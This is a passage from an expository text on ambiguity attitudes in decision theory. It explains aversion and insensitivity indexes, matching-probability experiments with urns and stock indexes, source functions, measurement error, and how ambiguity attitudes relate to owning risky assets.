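The cancellation is exact here because the matches lie on a straight line, but it can fail for curves. For example, the earlier function √p/(√p + √(1 − p)) gives an insensitivity of about 0.49 if the three events are equally likely, but 0.33 if their probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The aversion index is 0 in both cases. A difference in measured insensitivity between two people or two stock indexes may therefore partly reflect different beliefs.

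The 2018 indexes have the same letters as the 2011 ones but measure something narrower. The 2011 index describes the whole event weight, so someone who squares every probability, known or subjective, looks pessimistic about every source. The same person scores 0 on both 2018 indexes, because the distortion affects the known chance in the same way as the event.

The largest application so far is by von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*. Their data come from 2,177 people in a representative Dutch panel, who took part in up to six waves between November 2018 and May 2021. Participants chose between a known chance of winning 20 euros and a bet on what 1,000 euros invested in the Amsterdam stock index would be worth after six months. The average matching probabilities were:

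| Value after six months | Average match |
|---|---|
| Below 950 euros | 0.36 |
| 950 to 1,100 euros | 0.56 |
| Above 1,100 euros | 0.36 |
| At least 950 euros | 0.56 |
| Below 950 or above 1,100 euros | 0.42 |
| At most 1,100 euros | 0.52 |

The values for the single events sum to 1.28 and those for the unions to 1.50, so average aversion is modest (b is about 0.07) but insensitivity is high (a is 0.78). People valued a bet that wins on either a large fall or a large rise only slightly more than a bet on just one of them.

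Some of this is error. In 14 per cent of the possible comparisons, participants gave a higher match to an event than to a larger event containing it, and in each wave 55 per cent of them did so at least once. No theory that uses a capacity allows this. Von Gaudecker and colleagues therefore estimated a model in which each match is a point on a straight line, as in the example above, plus a random error. Their average estimate of insensitivity is 0.58. One reason it is lower than 0.78 is that the model caps each person's insensitivity at 1 and treats any excess as error.

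### People seek ambiguity when winning is unlikely

An average level of aversion conceals a reversal. Li, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored*, describe a fourfold pattern that Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen found when they reviewed the experimental literature:

| | Unlikely | Moderately or very likely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Ambiguity seeking | Ambiguity aversion |
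| Loss | Ambiguity aversion | Ambiguity seeking |

Li and colleagues' own experiment covers the row for gains. They asked 66 students in Rotterdam to bet on an urn of 100 balls in up to ten colours, with a prize of 500 euros. To reduce suspicion that someone had rigged the urn, the students chose the winning colours themselves. The experimenters then found the number of winning balls in a known urn that made it equally attractive. The median matches and the most common attitude for each number of colours were:

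| Winning colours out of ten | Median match | Most common attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.345 | Seeking (88% of students) |
| 3 | 0.365 | Seeking (80%) |
| 5 | 0.465 | Averse (77%) |
| 7 | 0.470 | Averse (95%) |
| 9 | 0.470 | Averse (97%) |

This is the reversal that Ellsberg expected for ten-colour urns. The median student would swap a bet on one colour only for a known chance of winning above 34 per cent, although there is no reason to think that colour has more than a 10 per cent chance. Increasing the number of winning colours from one to nine raises the known chance that students consider equally good by only 12.5 percentage points.

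Van Oosten and Wang's definitions don't classify people with such matches, like the earlier person who matches each of three index movements to 0.4 and each pair to 0.6. Maxmin expected utility can't describe them either, because it gives each event its lowest candidate probability, so the ten matches can never add up to more than 1.

The choice format may exaggerate the effect. Students chose from lists of known urns with 0 to 100 winning balls, and anyone who switched near the middle because they had no better idea would appear highly insensitive. A quarter of the possible comparisons between a smaller and a larger number of winning colours violated monotonicity, which suggests that some students switched for this reason.

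However, von Gaudecker and colleagues found the same reversal with a stock index, using single choices instead of lists. From their median estimates, they predicted that a person choosing between a bet on the index and a known chance equal to the event's subjective probability would bet on the index 95 per cent of the time when that probability is 0.25, 36 per cent when it is 0.5 and 1 per cent when it is 0.75.

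In *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018) used an urn experiment of this kind to study how people weight very unlikely events. People overweighted these events, and gave them more weight in isolation than as parts of larger events. About a third of the participants were close to ambiguity neutral. The others overweighted rare events enough that they could be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss.

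### Whether the distortion varies with the source

The first experiments on this question compared sources of uncertainty that people know to different degrees. Tversky and Fox found that basketball fans sought ambiguity in basketball games and avoided it in urns. Kilka and Weber found that German students were more averse to ambiguity and less sensitive to likelihood for a foreign share than for a domestic one.

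In 2005 Mohammed Abdellaoui, Frank Vossmann and Martin Weber used a single risk distortion g and inferred from choices the number ν(E) that g must transform to give each event E its observed weight W(E). These numbers did not have to add up like probabilities. Since some ν always fits the decomposition W = g∘ν, the study shows what ν looks like if g is the same everywhere, but doesn't test whether it is.

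Li and colleagues put the same 66 students through five treatments that varied the source and the prize separately. In the "kid" treatment, they saw a photo of a child whose schooling a charity in rural India had paid for, and bet on which of ten districts the child came from. In the "health" treatment, they imagined having a disease that any of ten viruses could have caused, and chose between a drug with a known success rate and one that works against only some of the viruses.

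| Treatment | Source | Better and worse outcome | Aversion b | Insensitivity a | Monotonicity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Urn | 500 euros or nothing | 0.15 | 0.81 | 25% |
| Week | Urn | 250 euros now or in eight weeks | 0.16 | 0.80 | 28% |
| Year (hypothetical) | Urn | 5,000 euros now or in ten years | 0.13 | 0.83 | 27% |
| Kid | Districts | 500 euros or nothing | 0.04 | 0.55 | 19% |
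| Health (hypothetical) | Viruses | 50 more years of life or one | 0.03 | 0.34 | 14% |

Changing the source made a large difference but changing the outcome made almost none. The basic and kid treatments give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the source. However, the kid treatment always came last, so practice may have helped the students discriminate. The health treatment changed both the outcome and the source, so it cannot show by itself which one mattered.

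The week treatment counts against models in which ambiguity aversion comes from applying an extra curved function to utility. In Strzalecki's version of multiplier preferences, for instance, ambiguity matters less when the difference between the two outcomes is smaller. Waiting eight weeks for 250 euros is presumably a much smaller setback than missing out on 500 euros, yet the students were equally averse to ambiguity in both cases.

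A single g with a capacity ν would fit these matches as well as a different distortion for each source would. The data do rule out a single distortion applied to additive probabilities in every source, because both indexes would then be 0 everywhere. The case for source functions is that the subjective probabilities passed tests such as the one with the middle quarters, so one curve per source can replace a separate number for every event.

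In *An experimental test of prospect theory for predicting choice under ambiguity*, Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2014) compared how well different models predict choices. Prospect theory with a source function for each source of uncertainty predicted better than subjective expected utility, Choquet expected utility and three models that consider several candidate probabilities and use the worst, the best or a weighted average of the two. In their standard forms, these five models don't distort known probabilities. The result therefore supports distorting probabilities and allowing for ambiguity in the same model, but it doesn't favour source functions over Choquet rank-dependent utility, which also does both.

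### Whether the attitudes go together across people

People who are pessimistic about known odds also tend to be pessimistic about unknown ones. Among the students in the 2011 experiment who played for real money, pessimism about known odds correlated with pessimism about each of the three natural sources, with coefficients between 0.78 and 0.86. The correlations for insensitivity were lower, between 0.50 and 0.72.

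But much of this correlation comes from how the source functions are defined and estimated. A source function combines the risk distortion with the person's attitude to ambiguity. If none of the students had cared about ambiguity, all their source functions would have equalled g, and the correlations would have been 1 apart from error. The experimenters also used a single estimate of each student's utility for all the sources, so a mistake in that estimate would shift all the student's curves in the same direction.

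Subtracting the pessimism index for known odds from the index for unknown odds is an unreliable way to isolate ambiguity attitude. If an experimenter overestimates someone's pessimism about known odds, the difference comes out too low, and this error produces a negative correlation between measured risk attitude and measured ambiguity attitude. Matching probabilities isolate ambiguity attitude better because they don't depend on g or utility.

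Two other findings suggest that the two attitudes are linked. In a 2007 experiment, Yoram Halevy added compound lotteries with known odds to Ellsberg's urns and found that people's attitudes to the lotteries were closely associated with their attitudes to the urns. This fits Segal's model, although the later compound-risk experiments described above found exceptions. Dean and Ortoleva's experiment found a link between people's choices in Allais's problems and their choices in Ellsberg's.

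All such correlations depend on how accurately experimenters can measure an attitude, and a single session does not measure it very accurately. Von Gaudecker and colleagues compared each person's estimates from the first three waves of their survey with those from the last three. The correlation was about 0.25 for ambiguity aversion and 0.36 for insensitivity, which would suggest that these attitudes are not very stable over time.

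They then corrected for measurement error with a method by Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv. The method predicts a person's score in one early wave from their score in another, then uses only the predicted part to forecast their score in a later wave. If the errors in different waves are unrelated, the predicted part is free of the noise that weakened the original comparison. The coefficients rose to 0.95 for aversion and 0.97 for insensitivity, neither statistically different from 1. The attitudes thus seem very stable, even though each measurement is poor.

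Measurement error weakens the observed correlation between risk aversion and ambiguity aversion. If two measures have independent errors, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a measure's reliability is its correlation with a repetition of itself. If the measures of risk aversion and ambiguity aversion each had a reliability of 0.25, an experimenter would observe a correlation of only 0.25 even if the two were exactly the same trait.

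Errors can also make a correlation too high. In one wave the participants bet on the coming winter's temperature as well as on the stock index. Someone tired or inattentive that day would make similar mistakes in both tasks. Von Gaudecker and colleagues therefore used the other waves to predict each person's attitude to ambiguity about the index, and compared this with their attitude to ambiguity about the temperature. The coefficient was 1.04 for aversion and 0.60 for insensitivity. People who dislike ambiguity about shares dislike it about temperature to the same degree, while insensitivity depends more on what the bet is about.

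This can be reconciled with the 2011 experiment, where pessimism varied with the source and insensitivity did not. That experiment compared average levels, whereas the Dutch survey compared how people rank. Everyone could be a little more averse to one source than to another without any change in their ranking. The 2011 experiment was also small, so it could easily have missed differences in insensitivity.

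If better measurements showed a true correlation of 0.6 between pessimism about known odds and aversion to ambiguity, this would not be evidence against a model with separate components. Choquet rank-dependent utility allows any combination of g and ν, and implies nothing about how common each combination is. Explaining the correlation would require another theory, perhaps one based on upbringing, general caution or a difficulty with numbers that affects both attitudes.

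Segal's model is easier to refute because it attributes the Allais choices and ambiguity aversion to a single cause. Under his conditions on the distortion, and with a symmetric belief about the urn, no one who makes the Allais choices should prefer the unknown urn. A stable group of people who do both would count against the model, but one session could not identify them reliably, because random errors alone would put some people in that group. A low correlation between the Allais choices and ambiguity aversion would be weaker evidence, because ambiguity aversion in the model also depends on what people believe about the urn, and differences in belief could hide a common cause.

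In Li and colleagues' experiment, the two parts of ambiguity attitude, aversion and insensitivity, had a correlation of 0.45 in the basic treatment and 0.15 in the health treatment. The two indexes cannot vary independently if the line fitted to a person's matching probabilities stays between 0 and 1, because aversion b must then lie between −a and a, where a is insensitivity. Someone with no insensitivity must then be ambiguity neutral, and someone with a little can be only slightly averse.

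Experiments are more informative about ambiguity insensitivity and ambiguity aversion when they change one and not the other. Baillon and colleagues (2018) found that time pressure made people more insensitive to changes in likelihood but not more averse to ambiguity. This fits the view that insensitivity reflects how well people can tell likelihoods apart, which takes time, while aversion is a matter of taste.

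### Shares, foreign and domestic

Investors hold more domestic shares than their expectations and attitude to risk seem to justify. Kenneth French and James Poterba documented this home bias in 1991.

Abdellaoui and colleagues' temperature data show how separate source functions could produce home bias in investment. The straight lines fitted to the average curves give an event with a subjective probability of ¼ a weight of about 0.35 if it concerns Paris and 0.29 if it concerns a foreign city. With linear utility, a 1,000-euro bet on the event is worth about 353 euros at home and 293 abroad, although the probability and the prize are the same. An economist who ignored source functions would attribute the gap to more optimistic beliefs about home. Kilka and Weber's comparison of a foreign and a domestic share also supports this explanation, but neither study observed what people own.

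In *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, Stephen Dimmock, Roy Kouwenberg and Peter Wakker used urns in a household survey to measure ambiguity aversion and insensitivity. More insensitive people were less likely to own shares or a private business. Ambiguity aversion was only weakly related to owning shares, which is surprising because theorists have usually attributed low share ownership to ambiguity aversion.

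Von Gaudecker and colleagues' results suggest that looking at the two components together is helpful. They sorted participants into four groups by aversion, insensitivity and the size of their random errors. The last two columns of the table compare each group's probability of owning risky assets, such as shares, funds or bonds, with that of the near-neutral group. The controls include wealth, income, education, numeracy and risk aversion.

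| Group | Share of sample | Aversion b | Insensitivity a | Gap in owning risky assets | Gap with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neutral | 30% | 0.00 | 0.28 | – | – |
| Ambiguity averse | 27% | 0.30 | 0.71 | −23 points | −8 points |
| Ambiguity seeking | 23% | −0.11 | 0.64 | −10 points | −2 points |
| High noise | 20% | 0.08 | 0.47 | −18 points | −5 points |

The averse and seeking groups are almost equally insensitive but differ clearly in aversion. With controls, the averse group is about 7 percentage points less likely than the seeking group to own risky assets, a significant difference when only 20 per cent of the sample own any. So aversion seems to matter among insensitive people. The remaining gap between the seeking and near-neutral groups is too small to distinguish from zero.

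Average risk aversion differs little between the groups. On an index with a standard deviation of 1, it is −0.10 in the near-neutral group, 0.09 in the ambiguity-averse group and about 0.01 in the other two. More risk-averse people are still more likely to be in the ambiguity-averse group when other characteristics are held constant. The index combines a general question about taking risks with a set of choices, so it cannot show whether this link comes from the distortion of known odds or from the curvature of utility.

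Differences in skill are much larger. The near-neutral group scores 0.63 standard deviations above the mean on numeracy, and the high-noise group scores 0.72 below it. The near-neutral group is also the wealthiest and best educated. These differences explain why the gaps shrink so much with controls, and some of what remains may reflect skills the survey did not measure.

Causation may also run the other way. People who own shares have reason to follow the market, which could make them better at judging how likely the Amsterdam index is to rise or fall. They would then look less insensitive because they invest. Comparing the two surveys can help here, since Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker found their link with urns, and following the market teaches shareholders nothing about urns. Misreported savings are a smaller worry, because von Gaudecker and colleagues repeated their analysis with administrative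 records of what people owned and the ambiguity-averse group still held the fewest risky assets.
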